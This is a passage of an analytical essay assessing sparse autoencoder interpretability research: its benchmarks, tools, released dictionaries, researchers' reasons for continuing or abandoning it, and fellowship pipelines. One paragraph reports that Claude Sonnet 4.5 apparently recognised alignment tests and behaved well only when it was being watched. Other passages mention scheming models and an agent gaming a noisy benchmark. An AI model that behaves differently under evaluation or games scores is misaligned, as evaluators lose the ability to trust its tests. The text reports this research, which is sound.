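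People also hope SAEs will help with discovery in auditing, where investigators search a model or its training data for problems nobody has described to them. Smith and colleagues counted auditing among the few promising signs for SAEs. Peng and colleagues mention a study of human ratings used to train models, in which an SAE revealed that raters often preferred toxic answers. They present this as an example of what SAEs can find, not as a comparison with simpler methods. Using a language model to read a few thousand of the ratings might have revealed the same preference.

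That possibility matters because Kantamneni and colleagues had already made such comparisons. Peng and colleagues classify that study as work on known concepts, but part of it was about discovery. One latent led the team to suspect that a standard dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences contained many wrong labels. They had three language models vote on 1,000 sentences, and the vote marked 25% of the labels as wrong. Using another latent, they found that AI-written texts in a second dataset tended to end with a full stop and human ones with a space. The team later found that ordinary logistic regression would have led them to both conclusions.

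On the sentences with wrong labels, however, the single SAE latent was right considerably more often than logistic regression, presumably because the regression had learned some of the labelling errors. Kantamneni and colleagues also point out that an SAE can separate many independent patterns, where a classifier gives only one. Their evidence suggests that SAEs are roughly as good as the baselines for discovery, but that is not enough to justify training a new SAE where none exists yet.

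### Retreat or prediction

SAE researchers named outside detection tasks in advance, as the standard for tools, adapted from Lakatos, requires. Smith and colleagues expected SAEs to have an advantage on new kinds of request, and Kantamneni and colleagues expected one when data were scarce or noisy. Both predictions failed, and successive new designs made no clear difference. Steering has a slightly better record, because the suggestion that poor labels were limiting SAEs led to a new test and better scores, though prompting still worked better. On these results, SAEs are a degenerating programme for detecting or steering towards concepts that people can already name.

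The use of SAEs for discovery is harder to judge. When Smith and colleagues reported their negative results, they noted that people expected methods like SAEs to help with safety because they can reveal features nobody anticipated, so discovery was not an excuse invented after the failures. The claim that the distinction between known and unknown concepts explains where SAEs succeed and fail did come later. Peng and colleagues drew this distinction to fit results they already had, so those results cannot confirm the claim, even under Zahar's more lenient rule.

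These results can still count in favour of SAEs. In the headline study, SAEs beat several simpler methods at a task unrelated to SAEs' own measures. The rhyming result is close to a novel fact in Lakatos's original sense, and reading the model's poems would not have shown when it chose the rhyme. Although there are only two successes, and one comes from a team that includes an advocate of the position, the detection work never produced any of this kind.

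The appeal to discovery could still become a mere retreat in two ways. First, Peng and colleagues allow that SAEs may also turn out to be good at acting on known concepts. This is sensible, but it means that only a failure at discovery could count against SAEs. Second, they use the name "SAE" for a family of related sparse methods, including the one behind the rhyming result. *Beyond SAEs* (2026), released in October, proposes sparse coding as a way to discover concepts more consistently. If that works better, it will support the assumption that sparse directions are the meaningful ones, but it will also be a reason to stop training SAEs, so defenders should not count it as a success for both.

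Supporters who defend SAEs as tools for discovery have therefore retreated from the original hope that a dictionary would capture the model's own concepts to the more modest claim that it can suggest ideas worth testing. Some confirmed results support this claim, and it could still be refuted. A blind audit would be a good test. The organisers would plant a different flaw in each of several models, then give some investigators an SAE and others an equal budget for probes, prompting and reading the training data. If the investigators with SAEs repeatedly found no more flaws than the others, and supporters responded by narrowing what they meant by discovery, the programme would be degenerating in discovery too. For now, researchers have a reason to use SAEs to look for the unexpected that doesn't depend on their past investment, but the published results don't give them enough reason to build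 another SAE-based detector for a concept they can already name.

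## Software libraries, released dictionaries and benchmarks as a reason to continue

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are easier to use now than they were before simpler methods outperformed them, because other people have already written the software, trained the dictionaries and described the latents. A newcomer has invested nothing in these tools, so she isn't acting on a sunk cost if she chooses SAEs because the tools are free. The tools could still lead a whole field to keep using a method for longer than the evidence justifies.

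### What the tools save

To use an SAE, a researcher first has to read and change a model's activations while it runs. TransformerLens is a free library for doing this, and depscope's package index page, *transformer-lens*, describes it as tailored for this kind of research. SAELens builds on TransformerLens. According to its project page, *Training and Analyzing Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs)*, SAELens lets people download trained SAEs, train new ones and make dashboards, which show the texts on which a latent is most active.

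Neuronpedia publishes dashboards online, so most users don't need to make their own. Visitors can search 50 million latents and other directions, either by description or by entering a text and seeing what it activates. Making dashboards takes so much computing that Decode Research, which supports the site, applied for a grant to pay for it. In the comments on the application, Manifund's *Decode Research compute for generating dashboards*, Nanda wrote that he had suggested the application and expected to fund at least part of it.

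Of these shared resources, released dictionaries save researchers the most work. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) released more than 400 sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Google's Gemma 2 models, or over 2,000 counting versions with different levels of sparsity. The project used over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3 and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations, roughly 22 million gigabytes.

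GPT-3 took about 3.14 × 10²³ operations to train. Repeating a training run that used a fifth as many, or 6.3 × 10²², would take one accelerator chip about 175,000 hours at 10¹⁴ operations per second. Cloud providers charge roughly $1.20 to $2.00 an hour per chip, so the run would cost between $210,000 and $350,000, not including storage or engineers.

That averages $105 to $175 for each of the 2,000 dictionaries, although the largest cost far more. A student could therefore afford to train a small dictionary for one layer, but could not easily match a suite that covers every layer. Even one dictionary can require a lot of storage. Lieberum and colleagues needed about 100 tebibytes to store the activations for eight billion tokens from a single place in their nine-billion-parameter model.

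*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues) provides eight measures of SAE quality and more than 200 open SAEs of seven designs. Someone with a new design can compare it with the old ones without retraining them.

### A cheaper next project

These tools reduce the work needed for the next SAE project without making SAEs work any better. In the inequality *V*′ − *S* > *V*, they raise *V*, the value of continuing, because they leave the researcher with less to do. She is right to count that. The field has a problem, however, when a promising rival method has no tools and no single group would gain enough by building them. Existing tools are still a weak reason to use an SAE as a detector, because the alternative, a linear probe, needs hardly any.

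Some evidence suggests that researchers cluster on models with released dictionaries. Three of the 2026 studies already described (the Stack Exchange steering test, the comparison with random baselines, and an audit of SAEBench) used Gemma 2, which Google released in 2024 and has since replaced twice. Gemma 2 also comes in small sizes that need less compute, and using it makes results comparable with earlier ones, so researchers may not have chosen it only for its dictionaries. The release of the Kinect similarly drew researchers to motion sensing.

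Tools do not always tie people to one method. Neuronpedia originally asked the public to explain individual neurons, then switched to helping SAE researchers, and has changed again since. By autumn 2026, only three of the nine releases featured on its homepage were SAE dictionaries or an SAE benchmark, and the site also supported probes and other directions. According to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, anyone can run a copy with their own model and data.

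### The same dictionaries in many papers

Many groups that use the same dictionaries also share any faults in them. Developers encourage this shared use by recommending defaults, much as EasyEdit's default layers spread through model editing. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) used the "canonical" Gemma Scope SAEs, loaded through SAELens, and cited the release's own page for the belief that they are reasonably useful. For the newer dictionaries, Google's *Gemma Scope 2 4B IT* recommends two of the four sizes and a medium level of sparsity.

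A fault in a popular dictionary can therefore look like a fault in SAEs generally, so several failures with one set of dictionaries may amount to fewer independent failures. Google DeepMind reported that the Matryoshka technique used in the second release of Gemma Scope "resolves certain flaws discovered in Gemma Scope". The obvious next step is to repeat the failed tests with the new dictionaries, but the technical paper for the release does not report repeating the harmful-request test that the same team's SAEs had failed in March. The paper mainly evaluates reconstruction, how often latents are active and how easily a language model can describe them.

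Successful results can also depend on the particular dictionary used. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* notes that Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points shared only about 30% of their features. A striking latent in a released dictionary might therefore be missing from another trained in the same way. Gemma Scope 2 includes some SAEs that differ only in their random seed, so researchers can now check this for a few layers without training their own.

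### What counts as progress

People who design SAEs have no ground truth to check them against, so they rely on indirect scores. Karvonen and colleagues found that gains on the older scores did not reliably improve practical performance. Matryoshka SAEs did slightly worse on those scores but much better on SAEBench's tests of whether latents separate one concept from another, so the choice of benchmark affected which design seemed best. Karvonen and Nanda helped create both SAEBench and the Matryoshka design, which is a reason to want independent checks.

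David Chanin, another of the benchmark's makers and a maintainer of SAELens, audited six of its measures in May 2026. Two did badly, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) and Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP). In SCR, researchers take a deliberately biased classifier, such as one trained only on data in which all the doctors are men, and measure how much of the bias disappears when they switch off the latents most associated with the irrelevant concept. In TPP, they switch off the latents that matter most for recognising one category, such as a profession, and check whether the classifiers for other categories still work.

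Chanin scored one Gemma Scope SAE five times, changing only the random seed. If those scores have a standard deviation of *s*, two single scores must differ by about 3.9*s* for 95% confidence that the difference is real.

| Measure | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing with one latent, 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Probing with one latent, 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
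| SCR, switching off 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, switching off 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is nearly as large as the score. Suppose a designer tries five variants that are exactly as good as the old SAE and reports the best. The highest of five random scores is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, which here is 0.024. She would seem to have improved the score by about 26%.

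SCR and TPP also failed simpler checks, and Chanin recommends using neither. When he switched off 500 latents, both scores fell as training went on, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one. He then scored a perfect SAE on artificial data with known features. At the standard setting, SCR ranked it below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, and TPP had almost no correlation with how closely a dictionary matched the true features.

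The remaining measures could distinguish very different SAEs, but not similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of the Matryoshka design three times each. Only 7 of 34 scores distinguished the variants with any confidence, and four of those measure reconstruction. On several other scores, a different variant scored best in each of the three training runs. Since designers often compare variants this similar, some of the progress they have reported on SAEBench is probably noise.

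Better reconstruction does not reliably show that a sparse autoencoder has learned the true features of its data. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that one recent design improved its reconstruction of artificial data by exploiting noise, without learning those features.

The most reliable measure in the audit came from Kantamneni and colleagues' negative study. The field has learned from this criticism, since SAEBench now uses the study's 113 datasets. But the score is only the accuracy of a probe that uses SAE latents, so a new SAE design can raise it and still do worse than an ordinary probe.

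Chanin compared the variants on only one small language model and could not check two of the six measures against artificial data. Even so, his audit strengthens the case that work on new SAE designs has been degenerating, because designers often cannot tell whether a new version is better, even by the tool's own measures.

### The releases after the negative results

In a 2024 progress update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said its two main goals were to scale SAEs to larger models and to do more basic science on them. By December 2025, the team had made that basic science a low priority, but it still released Gemma Scope 2, which required storing about five times as much data as the first Gemma Scope.

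In the technical paper, Google DeepMind cites as its reasons a surge of work using SAEs to study how models carry out multi-step tasks, and the encouraging research that came out of the first release. The team was "less excited about fundamental research into new SAE architectures" and invited others to test SAEs against simple baselines. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, a post for other researchers, mentions the change of priorities and says the team hopes the suite will still be useful to the community. The company's public announcement omits the change and looks forward to "practical and robust safety interventions" against jailbreaks and hallucinations. Google DeepMind (2024) had expressed much the same hope for the first release.

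Past investment made the second release easier because the team adapted its old training code and kept most of its old methods. This reduced the work still to be done, so relying on it was not a case of honouring sunk costs. The release also went well beyond ordinary SAEs, adding transcoders, which learn to imitate the computation inside a feed-forward module, and versions that span several layers, which suit the multi-step studies the team had cited. These reasons are enough to explain the release, but they don't rule out some attachment to a project the team had already built once.

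A similar release from another company makes sunk costs seem less necessary as an explanation. Alibaba had no stake in Google's dictionaries, but its Qwen Team released 14 groups of SAEs for seven of its own models in May 2026 (Qwen Team, 2026, *Qwen-Scope*). The team wanted SAEs to be practical tools for developing models, for example to find toxic training data or stop a model from slipping into Chinese while answering in English.

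The Qwen Team's paper makes a weaker case for SAEs than Google DeepMind's in one respect. Its introduction and its explanation for choosing SAEs do not mention the comparisons in which SAEs had done worse than other methods. Its two steering examples also do not compare SAEs with prompting, which had worked much better in earlier tests. The team may have had good practical reasons to prefer SAEs, but those examples do not show whether it did.

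Individuals have also continued. Chanin, who found the benchmark unreliable, still supplies dictionaries, and Neuronpedia lists SAEs he trained for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. His continued work is consistent with his argument that SAEs need better benchmarks.

### How much people use the tools

Monthly downloads of SAELens grew from 2,577 about two months after its first release in 2024 (Ecosyste.ms, *sae-lens*) to 16,800 by spring 2025, around the time of Google DeepMind's negative results (Ecosyste.ms, *pypi.org "sparse-autoencoders" keyword*). Over the next year they rose almost fivefold to roughly 79,000, based on 18,241 downloads in one week in May 2026 (depscope, *sae-lens*).

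This is weak evidence that five times as many people were using SAEs. Automated systems may download a package every time they test some code, and one researcher may install it on many machines. TransformerLens's 19,350 weekly downloads are not independent evidence, because installing SAELens normally installs TransformerLens too, so many of these may be the same downloads. Interpretability as a whole may also have grown. Still, the figures make it unlikely that people abandoned SAEs in large numbers.

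It is hard to find out how often Gemma Scope 2 has been downloaded, because Google DeepMind's landing page for the suite does not track downloads and the dictionaries are on separate pages. A team that justifies a release by its usefulness to others would do well to publish a count of the studies that use it.

Citations in new papers are another rough measure of whether researchers know about the negative results. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes a new design and cites SAEBench. *Beyond Token Scale* proposes another and cites Kantamneni and colleagues' negative study, while *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery* (October 2026) cites the comparison with random baselines. At least some of the people still working on SAEs therefore know about the bad results, unlike many who kept using causal tracing. A citation does not show whether they answered those results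 or ignored them.

### The same tools make criticism cheap

Free dictionaries help critics of SAEs as much as supporters. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* tests whether SAEs add much to the units a model already has in its feed-forward layers, and it used downloaded SAEs for three models instead of training new ones. Chanin likewise measured the noise in SAEBench on a dictionary that Google had paid for. Neuronpedia also hosts material from *AxBench*, the study in which prompting outperformed SAEs at steering.

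Without these releases, only a few well-funded laboratories could have run such tests on large dictionaries, and those laboratories had the most invested in the method. Supporters could also have dismissed a bad result by saying that the critic had trained a poor SAE. That defence is much weaker when the critic used a dictionary the supporters had recommended.

However, critics can only test what somebody has released. The key-value study also examined transcoders, but its researchers knew of no public ones for three of the models they mention. A method with few public artefacts may have a cleaner record than SAEs because fewer people have been able to test it. A fair comparison of SAEs with a newer rival would therefore consider how many serious attempts critics have made to show that the rival fails.

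### If AI makes the software cheap

AI systems that write code could weaken one reason for staying with an established method by letting a group build the software for a rival method more quickly. There is little direct evidence of this in interpretability so far. One of the makers of SynthSAEBench asked Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve SAEs on that benchmark. Overnight, a score for how accurately the SAE's latents matched the true features rose from 0.88 to 0.95. Releases of the SAELens library did not become more frequent, with 132 versions in roughly its first year and 107 in the next, although a version can contain a small fix or a major addition.

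Training dictionaries takes computing power as well as code, but some people use far less of it than Google did. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of a model with 27 billion parameters, with each SAE trained on 110 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope. Training all 64 would take about 50 hours and cost less than $100, by the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token and at the chip speed assumed earlier. Running the language model to produce the activations would cost extra. SAEs trained so briefly, and only on code, may be much worse, though these were good enough for their maker to use in training another model.

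Expertise may be harder to replace than code. SAELens has depended on one or two maintainers, and choosing a dictionary is easier than judging whether its latents are labelled correctly. Faults in benchmarks also become more serious when code is easy to produce. An AI agent that tried 100 equally good variants on TPP and kept the best would raise the score by about 2.5 standard deviations, or more than half its average value, without improving the SAE.

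## What researchers say about why they continued or stopped

Downloads and new releases show that people kept working on SAEs, but not why. The most direct evidence about reasons is what researchers have written when they gave up a line of work or defended it. This evidence is easily distorted, because people who know how something turned out tend to remember having expected it, and people who write under their own names have reputations to protect. None of the researchers below gives past investment as a reason for continuing, but they would probably not say so in public even if it had influenced them.

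Some parts of these accounts are more trustworthy than others. A reader can check the dates, compare an explanation with what the researchers wrote at the time, and see what they worked on afterwards. Admissions of error deserve extra weight, though less if admitting the error helps the researcher argue for something else.

### Google DeepMind's two statements

In March 2025, Smith and colleagues gave past investment as a reason to test SAEs. Their team and much of the field had put a lot of work into the method without known correct answers to check its results against, and they wanted to know whether it was useful. They reasoned that if SAEs would eventually help with hard problems such as detecting deception, they should already make something new possible. The team chose a task on which it thought SAEs might have an advantage, but linear probes performed better.

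The team found this disheartening, but not enough on its own to justify a change of direction. It also cited negative results from three other groups on other kinds of probing, steering, and unlearning (removing knowledge from a model). The few successes with clear comparisons to baselines had mostly come from niche or contrived settings. Given all this, the team made fundamental research on SAEs a low priority "for the moment". The steering study had used Gemma 2 models, as the team had, so the four failures were probably not fully independent. But they covered different tasks, which makes it less likely that the team had simply picked a bad one.

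The team kept using SAEs to explore mysterious behaviour in models, and said it might return to SAE research if it found an important and tractable direction or if somebody made significant progress on the core problems. Its new subjects included the differences between related models, models deliberately trained to deceive, and models that reason at length before answering. People who had trained SAEs could apply much of what they knew to these subjects, so switching was probably easy.

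In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, the Google DeepMind team looked back on its SAE work. By then it had also dropped the larger goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. The team said it had made "significant tactical errors" in 2024 by judging SAEs on how accurately they reconstructed activations at a given level of sparsity. It thought a perfect score would have been wonderful but was unrealistic, and that nobody knew what a slightly better score would make possible. The team felt that in the six months after *Towards Monosemanticity*, an influential SAE paper Anthropic published in 2023, it had learned little about whether SAEs could make any activation interpretable. In a talk the next day, Nanda said much the same about the first half of 2024.

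The team's main example of a better approach came from Anthropic. The company's alignment tests had found no misaligned behaviour in Claude Sonnet 4.5, apparently because the model detected that it was being tested. Researchers there took the difference in activations between two contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then showed misaligned behaviour about 8% of the time. SAEs did not beat this simple method, although people had hoped they would find cleaner directions for concepts.

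Admitting to tactical errors is embarrassing, but it also supports the post's advice that other researchers should use proxy tasks. Readers can check the team's account against earlier documents. The goals in its 2024 progress update fit its later description of that year, and its March and December explanations largely agree, though they differ in scale. In March the team said it was exploring other directions for now, and in December it described a strategic pivot over the past year. It may have made that larger decision gradually, or hindsight may have made several smaller decisions look like one.

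The team also admitted to a bias towards exciting, complicated techniques, and thought that many researchers persist too long with unproductive work. A bias towards complicated techniques differs from sunk costs because it would affect newcomers too. The team's statements can't show how much each contributed, or whether a team with less invested would have tested SAEs sooner.

### Whether the field followed the evidence or its leaders

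Christopher Potts, the Stanford adviser who wrote the rap about SAEs, says in his notes on the lyrics that for about ten months people talked as if interpretability meant SAEs. This began in May 2024, when Anthropic used an SAE to make a version of Claude bring up the Golden Gate Bridge in every answer. Potts says that most negative evaluations carried little weight until influential insiders began to criticise the method, and that opinion then swung against it much further than the evidence justified.

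Potts wrote in August 2024 that the rush to SAEs seemed premature and had no record of empirical successes behind it, so his criticism is not just hindsight. He thinks the rational response then was to spread the field's effort over several methods, which also follows from Kitcher's model. Potts has a stake in this, since his students led the steering benchmark on which SAEs did badly.

Others agree about when opinion turned. Lee Sharkey, who led the survey of open problems in interpretability, wrote in *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) that the DeepMind post seemed to have been the last straw. In *The Sparse Autoencoders bubble has popped, but they are still promising*, Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who co-created SynthSAEBench, calls it the apparent inflection point. The three men disagree about what should replace SAEs, or whether anything should, so their agreement on the timing is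 some evidence that it is right. However, they may all be repeating a story common in a small field.

Opinion could have turned in March 2025 because evidence had accumulated, rather than because people were following their leaders. The steering benchmark and the study of 113 probing datasets came out only weeks before the DeepMind post, so the timing fits either explanation. The DeepMind team cited both studies, so outsiders' criticism did influence at least some insiders.

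Giving extra weight to insiders can also be reasonable. Few groups had trained more dictionaries than DeepMind's, so its result was hard to blame on inexperience, and people who criticise their own method are less likely to be biased against it. That would justify a larger change of opinion about SAEs as detectors, but not giving up on interpretability. Potts says that some people he knows became more sceptical of the whole field.

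Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blamed deference. He said in response to the December post that the field should reflect on its "genius worship culture", citing the treatment of Anthropic's Chris Olah. He thought the disappointing outcome had been entirely foreseeable. He had left interpretability out of a 2021 list of research problems because he was sceptical of it, so he too had taken his position early. His correct prediction about the method does not prove his explanation for its popularity. The reluctance to challenge a star that Azoulay and colleagues described could also make a field lopsided, even if nobody worshipped its leaders.

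Garriga-Alonso thinks the retreat from SAEs was an overcorrection. He considers them the best attempt so far to break a model's activations into concepts, and suspects that the bad result on random models is mostly due to poor automatic labelling. His optimism is unlikely to come from a large early investment. He says SAEs never helped his own research, which used networks small enough to analyse by hand, and he paid little attention to them at the height of the excitement in 2024. He does have some stake in the method now, because he helped make a benchmark. He lists several ideas for training better SAEs but doesn't say what result would change his mind.

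These accounts all describe specialists' opinions, which can differ from what most users do. Downloads of SAELens kept rising, so any overreaction among specialists did not spread to everyone who installed the software.

### Changing the method but keeping the goal

Sharkey's own group left SAEs for a different method with a similar aim, and he uses Kuhn's idea of a crisis to explain why the field needed one. He says the first wave of interpretability studied individual neurons and ran into difficulty because many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A second wave began when researchers used sparse dictionaries to look for directions instead, but this approach also had unsolved problems. Researchers had no satisfactory definition of a feature. Small dictionaries missed features, while the features in larger ones often were not basic units. Researchers also did not know how to describe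 a concept that a model spreads over several layers.

The new method, parameter decomposition, divides the network's weights instead of its activations. If θ is the list of all the weights, researchers look for components such that

θ = *P*₁ + *P*₂ + … + *P*ₙ.

Each component should be as simple as possible, and the network should need only a few of them for any one input. For example, removing a component that stores the fact that the sky is blue should not affect text that doesn't use this fact. Sharkey expects this to help with feature absorption. An SAE can keep adding latents or making them sparser, but the components have to add up to the original weights, which limits how finely anyone can divide them.

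This explanation favours parameter decomposition, Sharkey's own proposed replacement, and the crisis he describes is partly a matter of impression. But he says that parameter decomposition solves these problems only in theory, because it does not yet scale well enough to show that it solves them in practice. Garriga-Alonso likewise attributes the group's departure to its theoretical views about concepts. Sharkey's move is also evidence against a simple sunk cost explanation. He was among the first to propose sparse dictionaries as a solution, in 2022, so if inventors always held on longest, he should have been one of the last to leave.

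Leo Gao of OpenAI has kept the goal that the DeepMind team gave up, which is to understand networks fully. He posted a personal defence of it, *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), four days after the team's announcement. He argues that full understanding could distinguish between explanations of a model's behaviour that look the same from the outside, for example when it is unclear whether the model is scheming, and that the knowledge is more likely to remain useful when models change.

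Gao also points to progress. In 2022, researchers explained one simple behaviour with a circuit of more than two dozen attention heads, or over 1,500 channels. His group can now explain behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons. He concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because his group trains new models to be easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one. He also says that every current technique scores zero on the strictest measures anyone can think of, and that full understanding may be impossible.

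Gao's reasons are about the future, and he names measures that could show whether the work is advancing, but he doesn't name a result that would make him stop. One reader objected that no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind, and that a weaker kind of understanding would be hard to tell apart from the pragmatic approach. If so, supporters could count almost any useful finding as progress towards the ambitious goal.

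Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, raised a different objection. In a comment under Google DeepMind's post, he argued that researchers who ask how their work will pay off within ten years will miss the most important discoveries. He said Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Ngo also complained that much of AI safety no longer aims to solve alignment, though he later clarified that he was not mainly talking about the DeepMind team. Rohin Shah, one of the researchers behind the March statement, replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements and that these could reduce the risk substantially.

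If nobody can foresee the uses of deep discoveries, failure on a proxy task is a weak reason to stop looking for them. Lakatos made a similar plea for young programmes. But Ngo's argument applies to every line of research that people pursue out of curiosity, including those that will never lead anywhere, so it can't help a group choose between them. The DeepMind team called ambitious reverse-engineering one bet among several, said it might still work, and did not ask everyone to stop. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how many people should work on it.

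Ngo has also written about his own past choices, which is rarer. In *What just happened?*, he says that money, prestige and being close to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. He recalls voting down a post that criticised AI companies, probably because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI. He argues that researchers can easily justify their work by choosing whichever possible future it would help in. He wrote this after leaving the company, which fits Kanodia and colleagues' prediction that such admissions come late. However, he was explaining his choice of employer, and the pressures he describes were status and fear rather than sunk costs. The confession also supports his wider criticism of the field.

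### MIRI's change of strategy

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations, has publicly changed direction twice. It started a new set of research directions in 2017. It reported in *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the work that had most excited its leaders had made limited progress. It said in its *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) that it was scaling this work back and looking for approaches more likely to succeed.

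Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, said more bluntly that the research had largely failed, meaning that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope in it to keep their main efforts there. They were still looking for another plan. MIRI was well funded and was not running a fundraiser that winter, so lack of money had not forced the decision.

MIRI took about as long to find a new plan as it had taken to decide that its old one had failed. It spent 2021 and 2022 re-evaluating its strategy, which was possible because it had received large donations and reduced its research ambitions. In early 2024, MIRI announced that it thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. It also said that the release of ChatGPT had made many more people willing to discuss the danger. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that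 its new top priority was therefore public communication and policy, though it would continue to support some technical research.

Both *V* and *V*′ had changed in the inequality *V*′ − *S* > *V*. MIRI expected less from alignment research than before. That alone would not have made other work worthwhile, but MIRI had also become relatively more hopeful that governments could agree to halt the most advanced AI development. At the end of the year, MIRI (2024) still said that a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction was extremely likely without an international effort by governments to suspend the most advanced AI research.

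MIRI also adopted the principle "keep your identity small", so that it could drop even beliefs and strategies that people regarded as typical of MIRI if they proved wrong. This is sensible advice against identity-protective reasoning. An organisation can easily adopt such a principle without following it, but MIRI had by then moved its main effort away from the kind of work it was best known for.

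### How the exits compare

The three groups that left a line of work did so for different reasons and at different speeds.

| Group | What came before the exit | How long it took | Who decided | What it did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's interpretability team | A failed test of its own and negative results from three other groups | Over a year of work on SAEs | The team | Moved to related subjects and kept SAEs as a tool |
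| Sharkey's group | Conceptual problems with sparse dictionaries | Two to three years from his early proposal to the first paper on the new method | The group | Developed parameter decomposition |
| MIRI | Slow progress and its leaders' loss of hope | Three years to scale back, then about three more to settle on a new strategy | Soares and Yudkowsky in 2020 | Turned to communication and policy |

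DeepMind's reasons are the easiest for an outsider to check, because other people can repeat the tests. People can also argue about the conceptual problems Sharkey raised, but no one else can measure Soares's hope, so a MIRI researcher who still had hope would have found it hard to show that Soares was wrong. This doesn't make MIRI's decision worse, because there may have been no good test for the problems it was working on, and two well-informed people losing hope can be a reasonable signal to stop.

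In all three cases, the people who gave up the work included some who had helped to start or promote it. According to the reputation models, such people should hold on longest, but these cases are a poor test of that prediction because they include only groups that both left and explained why. They leave out people who never left and those who left without explanation. Most people change direction quietly, as Hendrycks remarked when he thanked Nanda for the December post. The cases therefore show that champions of a method can abandon it, but not how often they do.

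The leaders of these groups could also redirect their own work, and no outside body appears to have forced them to. A funder or employer might have stopped the work earlier, or stopped something that was about to succeed. None of the three statements cites the end of a grant as the reason, so they don't support the idea that funding cycles decide when research groups change direction.

The groups differed most clearly in whether they had other work to move to. DeepMind's researchers could apply their skills to related problems immediately, and Sharkey's group had a new method of its own, but MIRI stopped its main research before it had a replacement. Ngo also says that changing one's worldview is hard when there is no clear alternative. A group that doesn't yet know what its alternative is can't simply compare *V*′ with *V*. It first has to fund a search for one, and MIRI could afford a long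 search only because it had money in reserve.

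## Early-career researchers and fellowships built around one method

Someone entering the field cannot spend as long looking for a new plan as MIRI's leaders could. She needs a paper within months and a job soon afterwards, and the quickest way to get both is often to use her mentor's method.

MATS is one of the main routes into alignment research. Its *Summer 2023* page lists 60 fellows and 15 mentors, while its *Summer 2026* page describes a record cohort of 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The average has fallen from four fellows per mentor to 1.2, which makes it harder for one mentor's favourite method to dominate a cohort. MATS now has seven tracks, including empirical research, theory, biosecurity and founding organisations.

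### From a mentor's agenda to a job application

People apply to streams, each led by one or more mentors with a research agenda, and mentors rank the applicants they want to work with. Applicants therefore have good reason to learn a mentor's methods before applying. How much choice fellows have later depends on the stream. According to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page, a mentor who works on cybersecurity benchmarks assigns the direction, while Anthropic's mentors pitch projects and give fellows about a week to try them. Projects in Lee Sharkey's stream should be at least informed by parameter decomposition and related ideas, according to MATS's *Lee Sharkey* page, but Sharkey won't tell anyone what to work on because he thinks people do better research when they care about the direction.

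The main programme lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Fellows traditionally submit a research plan midway and present their work at the end. Each fellow in the coming winter cohort will get $24,000 of computing, about a tenth of the lowest estimate of what it cost to train the first Gemma Scope.

Ten weeks is often too short to finish a research project. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes 36 fellows who stayed on for about four months. Almost all of them wanted to continue research that had gained momentum but was far from publishable. They needed their mentor's endorsement, a good research plan and outside funding to stay. Two conference deadlines in late May influenced what they focused on. MATS now offers funded extensions of 6 to 12 months and has recently accepted roughly 80% of the fellows who applied for them.

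After ten weeks on one method, a fellow may have a good reason to stay with it that doesn't depend on sunk costs. Suppose she needs two more months to finish a paper on SAEs and would need five to write one on another method. If her deadline is four months away, she can only finish the SAE paper. The ten weeks matter here because they shortened the remaining work.

After the programme, a fellow has to find a job. In a survey in the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them. They mentioned better research or technical skills 32 times, a stronger CV 30 times, professional connections 24 times and a mentor's reference 21 times. Responding was voluntary, so the survey probably over-represents alumni who did well. Connections and references are probably most useful among people who work on similar problems, so a fellow who changes method may face a switching cost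 because those connections and references become less useful.

MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security, but individual careers can be precarious. Of 18 fellows surveyed about five months after the spring 2024 extension, six were doing independent research, four were pursuing PhDs and three had no job. The survey found no clear case of a fellow who had planned to join a leading AI company and had done so. Fellows with uncertain prospects may prefer to keep publishing on a subject for which they are already known.

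Other programmes narrow the choice in different ways. LASR Labs, in London, puts newcomers into small teams that each spend about three months on one supervised project. Anthropic's fellowship, which supported the SAE project in the company's June 2026 updates, draws its mentors only from Anthropic.

### How many fellows worked on SAEs

MATS lists 38 papers for its summer 2024 cohort of about 90 fellows, and eleven of them use, build or evaluate SAEs. Three propose new designs, two propose ways to measure SAE quality, and four apply SAEs to a task, such as making a model forget hazardous biology. One offers a theory of what makes an SAE's explanations good, and one argues that SAEs do not find a model's basic units.

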